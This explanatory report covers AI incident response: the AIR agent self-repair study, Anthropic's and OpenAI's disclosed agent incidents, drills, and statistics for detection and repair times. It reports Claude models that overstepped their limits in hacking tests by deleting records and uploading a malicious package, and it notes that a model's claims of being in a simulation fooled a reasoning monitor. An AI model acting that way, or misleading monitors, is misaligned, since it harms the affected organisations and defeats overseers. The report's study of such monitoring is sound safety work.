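AIR was tested on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and an agent that uses a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agents were given risky tasks from existing test collections, and the results were judged by hand to decide whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The table adds up the results across all types of risk.

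| | Coding agent | Household robot | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Repeat prevented by a new rule | 535 (94%) | 138 (97%) | 43 (91%) |
| Average check time | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Average response time | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
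| Average eradication time | 49.3 seconds | 94.0 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

The coding agent's perfect repair record excludes 445 of its 567 incidents (78%), whose consequences Xiao and colleagues considered irreversible. That judgment is clearly right for a sensitive file posted online, but less clearly right for a faulty search pattern in a program, which the agent could presumably rewrite. Either way, for most of the coding agent's incidents, the study shows that AIR can detect the harm and help prevent a repeat, but not that it can undo it.

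The new rules reduced incidents when the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times. The coding agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third. Because the tasks were repeated, the improvement is weaker evidence of how the rules would work on unfamiliar ones. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

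Written repair instructions also helped. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and let the agents work out their own response, the browser agent repaired 77% of detected incidents, down from 98%, and its response took a third longer. This supports deciding on containment steps in advance, which human teams can also practise.

AIR's times do not predict how fast a human organisation would respond. The check time starts when a tool call triggers a rule, and the response time covers the whole clean-up, not just the time to the first containment action. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the coding agent fell to 85%, and some rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

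More importantly, nobody had to wake an engineer, agree on the severity, find the right team or call a vendor. The agent already had the tools and permission to make the repair. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their times with conventional security figures, which cover whole breaches and often run to days or months. AISI's staff were quick by human standards but still took up to an hour to contain their incident, after an alarm that came up to three days late.

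### Claude's unauthorised actions and the training pause

Anthropic took far longer to notice some of its own agents' actions. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment at an outside partner gave it to them. Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. The earliest of the three dated from April, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth from January, according to its later assessment.

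Anthropic gives no detection or response times in hours, but its dates imply that detection took about three months for the April incident and at least six for the January one. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the runs ended long before anyone could have contained them. By then one model had deleted an organisation's records. Another had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 systems had installed it. In the January incident, the model could not abort its task before it broke into outside systems, which suggests that agents also need a reliable way to stop.

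The pause therefore served to prevent new incidents rather than contain the old ones. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier parts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), Anthropic said it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

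The new monitor for tests looks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI, which had paused some training for two weeks after its own incident, chose a slower safeguard. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Half an hour is reasonable for a person, but AIR's coding agent, which takes about ten seconds per task, could finish nearly 180 tasks in that time.

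When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the live blocking ones reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. AIR may have the same weakness, since it relies on the agent to judge whether it has caused an incident. An agent's statements are less likely to mislead a check on network traffic, and such a check exposed the agents at AISI.

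In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after saying it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions that affected some US government websites, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

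### What organisations say they do

Few organisations publish accounts as detailed as these. To find out how organisations respond more generally, Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort them into 32 types. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error removed nine more, leaving 6,893. The table gives the range across the three databases.

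| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation or restricted sales | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

An entry can appear in several rows. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the problems and restored the service that spring, though it said it believed it had complied with the law.

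The databases, like Bajaj's collection of incidents, over-represent what becomes public, such as lawsuits, so these figures do not show that only a quarter of operators contain their incidents. Articles rarely report an operator's silence, so denial and avoidance are probably more common than the table suggests. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not verify that anyone carried out the reported actions or that the actions worked. In a check of 375 statements extracted from the articles, 87% were faithful to the source. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution, so a company's claim to have fixed a fault can be recorded as fact.

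Such records can also get the order of events wrong. One of the three databases belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI-generated summary of the Claude incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), presents Anthropic's organisational changes as a result of the incidents. But Anthropic had begun moving about 150 engineers to security and related work in April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents.

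## Rehearsing the incident response plan

Containment steps save time only if the people on call can find them, have permission to use them and know that they work. A response plan sets out in advance who does what during an incident, and a rehearsal shows whether people can follow it.

Many organisations seem to have an incident response plan but not the ability to carry it out, though the evidence cited here is experts' impressions rather than measurements. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, gave one finding from an expert roundtable in Athens the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, makes the related complaint that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans.

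### What a usable plan contains

Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the US investment firm In-Q-Tel, argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding the cause of a fault can take weeks, and somebody has to decide what happens to the system during that time. The pharmacy's plan could fit on two pages:

| Part of the plan | The pharmacy's entry | What can go wrong if nobody has tried it |
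|---|---|---|
| Triggers | One wrong dose, or three false statements about orders within an hour | Staff argue about whether this is an incident |
| People | An incident commander and two named deputies | The commander is on a flight |
| Authority | The engineer on call may block a topic or stop the assistant without asking | She waits for approval |
| Contacts | The model vendor's emergency line, the database team, the duty pharmacist, a lawyer | A number is out of date, or the list is on the server that is down |
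| Containment steps | Exact commands, with the date when each last worked | The old version no longer loads |
| Evidence | Prompts, version numbers, original conversations, a log of every action taken | Undoing the change overwrites it |

Organisations can start from a public template, such as the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, but they have to fill in the names, numbers and commands themselves.

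The entry on authority is the most likely to meet resistance. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives an example in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and lawyers are consulted. This arrangement suits a decision to withdraw a product for a month, but at three in the morning, calling a lawyer could take longer than the rest of the response. Microsoft advises that an unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with the damage a late one can do. The same reasoning supports letting the on-call engineer take any step they can reverse within minutes.

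The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying evidence for investigators before containment, while Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Copies matter because a language model's answers vary, so engineers cannot recreate a lost conversation by asking again. But if copying the evidence takes 20 minutes, customers receive wrong doses for 20 more minutes. The pharmacy can avoid most of this conflict by routinely saving every version of the prompt and leaflets, so that a copy already exists when the alarm goes off. If no copy exists, containment should come first whenever someone could get hurt.

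Brennen adds a question few engineers would think of during an incident: when to keep watching a fault instead of stopping it. Watching an intruder for an hour may reveal how they got in, but no similar benefit would justify letting the assistant keep misquoting doses.

### Discussions, drills and planted faults

The basic guidance on rehearsal is the *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (NIST SP 800-84; Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006). It distinguishes discussions around a table from "functional exercises", in which people carry out their duties in a simulated setting. It uses the word "test" only for checks on equipment, such as cutting the power to a server. Chaos engineering extends such tests to whole services and the people who run them.

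| Form | What happens | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table exercise | People discuss what they would do | Gaps in the plan, disputes over authority, missing contacts | Any real time, or whether a command works |
| Drill | People respond with the real tools on a copy of the system | Response and mitigation times, wrong turns, whether the old version loads | The load and confusion of a live incident |
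| Planted fault | Engineers break something in a test or live system | Whether monitors notice and fallbacks start | Faults that nobody thought of planting |

Tabletop exercises take little time to run. Grance and colleagues allow two to eight hours, with a facilitator who asks questions and a data collector who takes notes. They advise a short scenario because participants tend to spend their time picking apart a long one. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute version about a fictional AI system. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests running tabletop exercises every quarter.

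The published findings are mostly about contacts and decisions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI exercise in June 2024, a four-hour discussion with participants from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA and the companies learned whom to contact in each other's organisations. This result is modest, but an overloaded or outdated phone line can delay a response by an hour.

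*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more recent exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose country had backed a fictional AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks become a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. After an exercise on computer failures, UHN, a hospital network in Toronto, similarly concluded that staff should declare a widespread outage early. The problem of missing triggers seems to be the same for a cabinet and a hospital as for a pharmacy's engineers, despite how little they have in common. Holland & Knight's *AI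 Interrupted* (2026) announces another exercise, for April 2026, on businesses' dependence on AI, and gives its aims but no results.

CISA's exercise was about attacks, and the playbook from its partnership with industry also defines incidents in terms of attacks. Under that definition, as NIST quotes it, an incident must threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", so an employee's careless edit to a system prompt would probably not count. But Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. The share may have changed since chatbots became widespread, which happened after that count ends, but an operator who rehearses only attacks is still likely to be unprepared for ordinary mistakes.

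### Google's disaster tests

Google rehearses for incidents by breaking its own systems. It began its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes how the company takes down live systems for several days a year and keeps key experts and leaders from helping.

In one test, engineers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters by shutting down a data centre. Some teams tried to keep their services running on their own workstations, but this failed because the testers also disconnected the headquarters to reflect its closeness to the earthquake. The shutdown also broke the login systems in ways that few had expected, and most teams could not log in to their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the alarms, but the setting to redirect the alarms depended on a system that was down. An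 internal approvals system still worked, but it was useless because everyone who could approve requests or change the list of approvers was at headquarters.

A tabletop exercise might have exposed the missing approvers, but probably not the login failure, because everyone would have assumed they could log in.

Google's DiRT tests have caused accidental outages and some loss of revenue, even though a technical team reviews each test, every test has a plan for reversing it, and a command centre watches them all. Google also exempts services that it already knows would fail, because breaking them would teach it nothing. Running a test in an isolated copy is safer, but the result may not apply if the copy's settings differ from the real system's.

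Whether to rehearse on the copy or the live service should depend on what would happen to customers if the safeguards failed. The pharmacy could turn off the leaflet search for 1% of real conversations to see whether the assistant hands dosing questions to a pharmacist, provided the output filter would block any dose the assistant quoted from memory. The likely result is a few unnecessary phone calls. The pharmacy should never plant a wrong dose in the live service, however good the monitor is supposed to be.

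### A drill with false refund promises

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant also answers questions about orders, and the pharmacy does not refund opened medicines. For the drill, a controller (one of the people running it) changes the system prompt on a copy of the assistant so that the copy promises a full refund on any medicine within 60 days. Air Canada had to pay a customer after its chatbot made a similar promise.

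The drill runs on a copy of the live service with the same logs, alarms and controls. Another language model plays the customers and holds five conversations a minute. One of these is about a refund, so the copy makes about one false promise a minute. Staff know that a drill will take place this month, but only the director and two controllers know that it starts at 14:10 on a Tuesday. The director has asked the incident commander not to answer the phone, so that the team has to find a deputy.

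Grance and colleagues recommend scripting each message with its time, sender, recipient and channel, and listing the action that it should prompt:

| Time | Sender, recipient and channel | Content | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | None | The controller changes the prompt | The monitor raises an alarm |
| 14:30 | Customer to support desk, by chat | Asks where to send opened tablets for the promised refund | The desk alerts the engineer on call |
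| 14:45 | Second customer to support desk, by email | Complains, with a screenshot of the promise | Someone estimates how many customers are affected |
| 15:00 | Finance to engineer on call, by phone | Refund requests are at four times their usual number | The team reviews the severity |
| 10 minutes after containment | Lawyer to the acting commander, by phone | Asks who received the promise | The team lists the conversations |

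If nobody has noticed the fault by 15:10, a controller reveals it so that the team can still practise the response, and the record sheet shows "not detected within 60 minutes". The director ends the drill at 16:10, or earlier if the team has restored the old prompt, checked it with 20 refund questions and listed the affected conversations. A real incident, or any sign that the drill has affected the live service, ends the drill immediately.

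Several safeguards keep the drill from affecting real customers. The copy has no connection to payments, customer accounts or outgoing email, and the logins for the drill do not work on the live service. A second engineer, who takes no part in the drill, watches the real assistant throughout. The controllers have already practised removing the changed prompt. Every alarm and message is labelled "exercise", so that nobody edits the live prompt by mistake or tells a customer about a refund problem that does not exist.

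The drawback of that label is that the engineer will know this is the drill she was expecting, so she may respond faster or more carefully than usual. The label does not affect how quickly the automatic monitor reacts.

Here is a completed record sheet, with invented results:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Onset | 14:10 |
| Detection | 14:38, by the support desk after the first complaint. No alarm from the monitor |
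| First containing action | 14:58, a setting that sends refund questions to a person |
| Containment | 15:09, when the setting had reached every server |
| Repair | 15:34, earlier prompt restored, all 20 questions answered correctly |
| Wrong turns | One, a restart of the search tool (8 minutes) |
| Authorised person reachable? | Commander no, first deputy no, second deputy after 9 minutes |
| Evidence | Changed prompt saved, list of conversations complete |

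Detection took 28 minutes, response 20, mitigation 59 and repair 84. At one false promise a minute, about 59 customers would have received one.

Only the last eight of the 28 minutes measure the support desk's response. The monitor missed the fault, and the desk learned of it from a message that the controllers had scheduled for 14:30, so the script determined the first 20 minutes. In a real incident, the first complaint might have come after five minutes or two days. The sheet should record that the monitor failed and that the desk took eight minutes to recognise the problem and pass it on. An average of detection times over several such drills would mostly reflect when the controllers chose to send their complaints.

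The team spent nine minutes of its 20-minute response looking for someone with the authority to block the topic, eight on the search tool and three changing the setting. The response would have taken 11 minutes if the plan had let the engineer block the topic herself. Checking the search tool was reasonable, since an outdated policy page could have caused the same symptom, but restarting it before looking at what it had returned was a mistake.

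The pharmacy can check some of this without a full drill. Grance and colleagues note that teams can combine tests with routine work, such as restoring a backup. An engineer could restore last month's prompt on the copy after every release, and could phone the deputies once a quarter at an inconvenient hour.

### What ten planted faults can show

A single drill shows how one team handled one fault, so the pharmacy has to plant many faults to estimate how often its monitors notice them. Suppose it plants ten in the copy over a year and the monitors find seven. The best single estimate of the detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If the true rate were 35%, the monitors would find seven or more of the ten about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 93%, they would find seven or fewer equally often.

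Even finding all ten faults would leave the interval's lower limit at 69%. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%. Holding 100 drills with people is impractical, but a program can plant 100 faults in a copy of the system and record which alarms go off. Operators should therefore measure monitors separately from teams.

Comparisons between years are even weaker evidence. If the pharmacy finds seven of ten faults this year and nine of ten next year, its detection rate may not have improved. If its true rate were 80% in both years, it would see a gain at least that large by chance about one time in five.

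The interval also accounts only for chance variation, not for differences between planted and real faults. Engineers plant the faults they can imagine, and before 2026, few people testing Claude Code would have thought of a bug that appears only after a session has been idle for an hour. Replaying faults from past incidents helps, especially ones the monitors missed, although engineers may since have adjusted the monitors to catch them.

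### Does rehearsal shorten real incidents?

Rehearsal probably speeds up the procedures that people have practised, but there is almost no evidence from AI systems. The exercises by CISA and by Shamir and colleagues were discussions, so they could not measure how fast people act.

In Google's first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 did, and Google discovered that the line held only 40 callers. People had learned where the plan was, and Google had found a fault it could fix. This improvement between drills does not show that Google's real outages became shorter. If they did, the drills may not be the cause, because a company that spends this much on tests is presumably improving its systems in other ways too.

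Medicine has better evidence, because hospitals record the times of real emergencies. *Retrospective cohort study of diagnosis–delivery interval with umbilical cord prolapse* (Siassakos, Hasafa and colleagues, 2009) examined births in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby and staff have to deliver quickly. It compared 34 cases from before a British maternity unit introduced team drills with 28 from afterwards. The median time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5. The study had no comparison group and the cases span more than a decade, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall.

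The finding may not carry over fully to AI incidents. Cord prolapse is a known emergency with a known procedure, and the study started timing staff only after they had made the diagnosis. Restoring an earlier prompt is a similar task, and practice should speed it up. But working out that the prompt is at fault is a different skill, and a drill on refunds may do little to help staff find the next fault, which will be somewhere else.

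An operator could test how drills affect its own response times by introducing drills to some teams before others, in random order, and timing everyone's incidents in the same way. Most operators would have too few incidents for this test. If about two thirds of response times fall between roughly a third and three times the typical value, the operator would need about 120 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction.

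Response times from drills are likely to be too good, partly because organisers follow the standard advice to prepare participants beforehand. A real incident may come many months after anyone last read the plan. Grance and colleagues recommend inviting participants in writing as soon as possible and briefing them a week or more before a drill. For tabletop exercises, they suggest sending any advance guide about a week ahead, because people who get it much earlier may forget what it contains.

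A team that practises the same false-refund scenario every spring will check the system prompt first, and its response time will fall whether or not it has become better at diagnosis. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests rotating scenarios, and Microsoft recommends rehearsing new ones.

Drills also take place when the right people are available. Google considers this an advantage of DiRT because experts can step in if a test causes a real outage, but it makes recovery look easier than it would be on a public holiday. To offset this, Google excludes key staff, and in one exercise it took down data-centre clusters and offices without notice. The pharmacy could have a computer pick a random hour of the month for each drill, including nights and weekends, and leave out whoever solved the last one.

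## Measuring and comparing detection and repair times

A drill produces one set of times, but a year of real incidents produces a long list, and managers usually want a single figure. The choice of figure matters because incident times vary so widely. Suppose the pharmacy had eight incidents last quarter, with these mitigation times (from onset to containment) in minutes:

12, 18, 25, 35, 45, 65, 80, 2,600

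The figure of 80 comes from the incident on the morning when doses were swapped. In the longest incident, the assistant quoted an outdated delivery policy for most of a weekend before anyone noticed.

For n times sorted from shortest to longest, the usual summaries are:

mean = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) ÷ n

median = the middle time, or the mean of the two middle times if n is even

75th percentile = the time at position 0.75 × n, rounded up

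| Minutes | All eight incidents | Without the longest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 360 | 40 |
| Median | 40 | 35 |
| 75th percentile | 65 | 65 |

All of these figures are correct. The median is the best guide to an ordinary incident, but it would still be 40 minutes if the weekend fault had lasted a month. The mean reflects the total time customers were exposed to faults, 90% of which came from that one incident, but no incident lasted close to 360 minutes. Percentiles also depend on the software, since many spreadsheets interpolate between neighbouring values and would give 69 minutes instead of 65.

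Customers tend to experience longer incidents than the mean suggests, because more of them encounter a long incident than a short one. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains this as a case of the inspection paradox. If customers arrive at a steady rate, the average length of the incident they encounter is

(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

For the pharmacy, that is 39 hours, compared with a mean of six. In Brooker's example, the median outage lasts 30 minutes and one in 100 lasts ten hours or more. The mean outage lasts just over an hour, but the outage a customer encounters lasts about six hours on average. Customers arrive halfway through on average, so their remaining wait would be about three hours. Brooker therefore objects to the common practice of trimming the longest incidents before averaging.

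Real incident times are just as uneven. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analyses 591 incidents from 2025 on the status page of the internet company Cloudflare. Most were fairly short, but one lasted about 18 days. The analysis leaves out billing problems, the four longest of which lasted between 22 and 223 days. If all four had occurred in 2025, including them would have raised the mean by more than 14 hours.

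Duration alone is a poor measure of harm, since the 18-day incident was minor and the longest critical incident lasted less than eight hours.

### Uncertain onsets, open incidents and undiscovered faults

Before comparing averages, an operator has to decide which times to include. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes the rule at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which measures detection time from when customers first feel the effects, even if monitoring missed that moment. This works well for an outage, but when answer quality declines, engineers may know only that the fault began some time between two events.

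In that case, the pharmacy can calculate with both the earliest and the latest plausible onset. If the weekend fault could have begun up to 16 hours earlier than the engineers first thought, the mean would be between 360 and 480 minutes, while the median would stay at 40. The end of an incident can be just as uncertain. Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, draws on a database of more than 10,000 public incident reports and calls durations "fuzzy on both ends", because somebody has to decide when each incident started and stopped.

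Leaving out incidents that are still open causes a more predictable error. It makes an operator look faster, because long incidents are the most likely to be open when someone compiles the figures. If the weekend fault had still been open at the end of the quarter and the pharmacy had counted only closed incidents, its mean would have been 40 minutes. Counting only closed incidents is common. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, from the software company's public handbook, covers only incidents that have a resolution time.

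A better method is to count an open incident as lasting at least as long as it has so far. Once the weekend fault had lasted longer than 80 minutes, the pharmacy knew that its median would be 40 minutes and its 75th percentile 65, however long the fault went on. It could not know the mean until the incident ended. If several incidents are open at once and some began only recently, the operator can use the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which includes each open incident up to its current age.

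Detection and repair times cannot be measured for a fault that nobody has noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in one personal-assistant system, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, but people found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output. Wu runs the system and had no independent reviewers. Wu also points out that the count excludes failures that are still silent, so the longest may have lasted more than 60 days.

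Better detection can therefore make the figures look worse. If the pharmacy audited old conversations and found a fault that had started 60 days earlier, this ninth incident would raise its mean from six hours to almost seven days. A manager who looked only at the mean might cancel the audits.

### Two studies of incidents at Microsoft

Two studies of Microsoft's internal records provide rare data on incident times at a large AI provider. Chen and colleagues covered June 2020 to February 2024, so their results are now dated. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, partly by searching incident titles for words such as "GPT", and the same number from other cloud services.

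| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people reported | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean mitigation time, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft's policy was to hide the actual numbers, so outsiders cannot convert the units into hours. The ratio of the two means is about 1.7, although the study also gives it as 1.83, with no explanation for the difference.

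The generative AI services were harder to monitor, perhaps partly because they were new. Nearly 46% of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Engineers also used quick, improvised fixes for more than half of the incidents in other services, compared with 22% of those in generative AI services. This difference explains only part of the gap in repair times, since generative AI incidents took longer for every type of fix.

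Chen and colleagues also found that engineers contained incidents faster when a monitor had reported them or a troubleshooting guide was available. Both probably help, and monitors sent about 91% of their incidents to the right team at the first attempt. But companies write monitors and guides for faults they already know, which would be easier to fix anyway. Low-severity incidents took longest because engineers often left them unresolved, so the mean time across all severities partly measures how long a company tolerates minor problems.

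Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 severe incidents from a shorter and more recent period, April to June 2025, all on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. In 115 of them (74%), an alarm went off before any customer reported the problem. The 75th percentile of mitigation time, measured from onset, was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May. The researchers attribute the rise to manual work, especially urgent changes to code or settings, which 28% of the incidents required.

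In another 48% of the incidents, engineers only monitored the fault or took no action, typically because it was temporary or cleared by itself. The mitigation time in those cases is mostly how long the fault lasted, so training engineers to respond faster would hardly change it.

It is tempting to read the two studies as a trend, because people reported 38% of incidents in the older one while alarms missed only 26% in the newer one. But the studies counted different things:

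| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Many generative AI services | One platform that runs models |
| Severity | All levels | Severe only |
| Automatic detection | A monitor reported the incident | An alarm preceded any customer report |
| Mitigation time | Mean, in hidden units | 75th percentile, in hours |
| Open incidents | Excluded | Not discussed |

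Severe faults are more likely to set off alarms, so the newer study could show better detection even if Microsoft's monitoring had not improved. Ranganathan and colleagues also warn that the platform changed during the three months they studied and that its records may have gaps.

Neither study is a good measure of harm from wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of the severe incidents they examined more closely involved invalid outputs, a category that includes poor answers and faulty content filters. They say these are hard to detect and that users often report them. Ranganathan and colleagues assign an error code to all 156 of their incidents, so their data contain few, if any, cases like the swapped doses, where the service returned a wrong answer with no error code. Neither study counts how many people acted on a bad answer.

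### Davidovič's objection to mean repair time

Even a complete list of accurate times may not show whether an operator is getting faster. The best-known argument for this comes from Google's Štěpán Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running. Davidovič tested mean repair time with a simulation:

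1. Draw two random groups of incident times that follow the same pattern as a real company's.
2. Shorten every time in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that always works.
3. Compare the two means.
4. Repeat this many times with new random groups.

FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results for three companies. Every incident in the improved group had been shortened, yet that group's mean was higher than the other group's in 38%, 40% and 20% of the runs. The mean fell by at least 15 minutes in only 49%, 50% and 64%. Davidovič concludes that such averages are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis".

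The monthly mean can also change when the underlying distribution of repair times hasn't. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated 12 months with 25 incidents each, all drawn from a distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly mean started below five minutes, rose to about 12, gradually fell again and jumped in the last month. A manager could easily have invented a reason for each change, although all of them were random. The simulation exaggerates the problem, though, because its distribution produces such extreme values that its variance is infinite, and the post offers no evidence that real incidents follow it.

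Percentiles describe a typical incident better than the mean does, but they still vary by chance. Benninghoff (2025) reports in *Measuring Incident Duration* that Davidovič found the median and the 95th percentile did not reliably show the improvement either.

Benninghoff nevertheless thinks it would be a mistake to give up measuring durations, and asks how many incidents an operator would need. Benninghoff's simulation uses the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back:

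geometric mean = exp((ln t₁ + ln t₂ + … + ln tₙ) ÷ n)

One very long incident affects this figure much less. For the pharmacy's eight incidents, it is 57 minutes. Benninghoff modelled the incident times on one of Davidovič's companies, with a median of about 70 minutes and 5% of incidents lasting more than nine hours. Benninghoff then counted how often a standard statistical test detected an improvement.

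| Incidents in each group | True reduction in times | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of records before a change and 40 after it to detect a 10% reduction reliably. But it could detect a halving within two years, and researchers could find smaller effects by combining data from many companies. Davidovič's argument therefore seems to hold for small changes but not for large ones. Benninghoff's figures are still optimistic for real records, because the simulation has no incidents that are still open or have uncertain start times, and its times follow exactly the distribution that the test assumes.

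The rise at Microsoft from 32 to 49 hours may also be due to chance. If incident times there varied as widely as in Benninghoff's simulation, and each month had about 52 severe incidents, two months with no real difference would show a gap at least this large about one time in five.

Operators are more likely to see an improvement if they measure only the stage they are trying to shorten. The Chief I/O's *How to Analyze Incidents Better with the Right Metrics* quotes Davidovič's warning that including other stages makes the effect of a change harder to see. Suppose a new alarm at the pharmacy halved detection times, and every incident resembled the morning of the swapped doses. Detection time would fall from 42 minutes to 21 (50%), mitigation time from 80 to 59 (26%) and repair time from 300 to 279 (7%). With 100 incidents before the change and 100 after, and the same relative spread at each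 stage, the pharmacy would almost certainly see the improvement in detection times but would probably miss it in repair times.

FireHydrant suggests grouping incidents by severity or by how they were discovered. This makes comparisons fairer, since a quarter with many minor incidents may otherwise look slow. But if the pharmacy divided eight incidents into four groups, each would have about two, far too few to show a trend.

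Others would rather study individual incidents in depth. Nash recommends recording how many people and teams took part, whether other incidents were happening at the same time, and what near misses revealed. For the weekend incident, such a review might find that a customer complained on Saturday but nobody was reading the support inbox. That finding would help the pharmacy more than any average. But in-depth reviews do not show whether response is getting faster overall, and Nash admits there is no data yet to support the belief that companies that do this work have an advantage.

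Mean repair time remains popular despite the criticism. In a podcast Google (2026) recorded at an engineering conference, guests complained that a keynote had brought it back. One of them, Colette Alexander, added that a three-week incident may hardly affect a business, while a ten-minute one can do serious damage.

### When eight incidents become four

A drop in the number of incidents, like a drop in their length, can be hard to interpret. Suppose the pharmacy has eight incidents in one quarter, introduces a new release test, and has four in the next. Chance could easily explain that decrease.

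If the underlying rate had not changed, and the incidents were independent, each of the 12 would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, like 12 tosses of a coin. The chance of four or fewer in the second quarter is

(1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.19

The terms in the bracket are the numbers of ways to place zero, one, two, three or four of the 12 incidents in the second quarter, and 4,096 is the number of ways to distribute all 12. Without any improvement, a fall at least this large would occur about one time in five, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 39% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of 89% to a rise of 87%.

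The data are compatible with a large improvement, no change or a deterioration, so they don't show that the release test failed. If the pharmacy had had 32 incidents in the year before the test and 16 in the year after, a fall that large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

Real incidents are harder to compare than coin tosses because one cause can produce several incidents, which makes the counts vary more. If the pharmacy handled half as many conversations in the second quarter, four incidents would be the same rate as eight in the first. And if it had switched off a monitor by then, it might simply have noticed fewer incidents.

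### How targets distort the times

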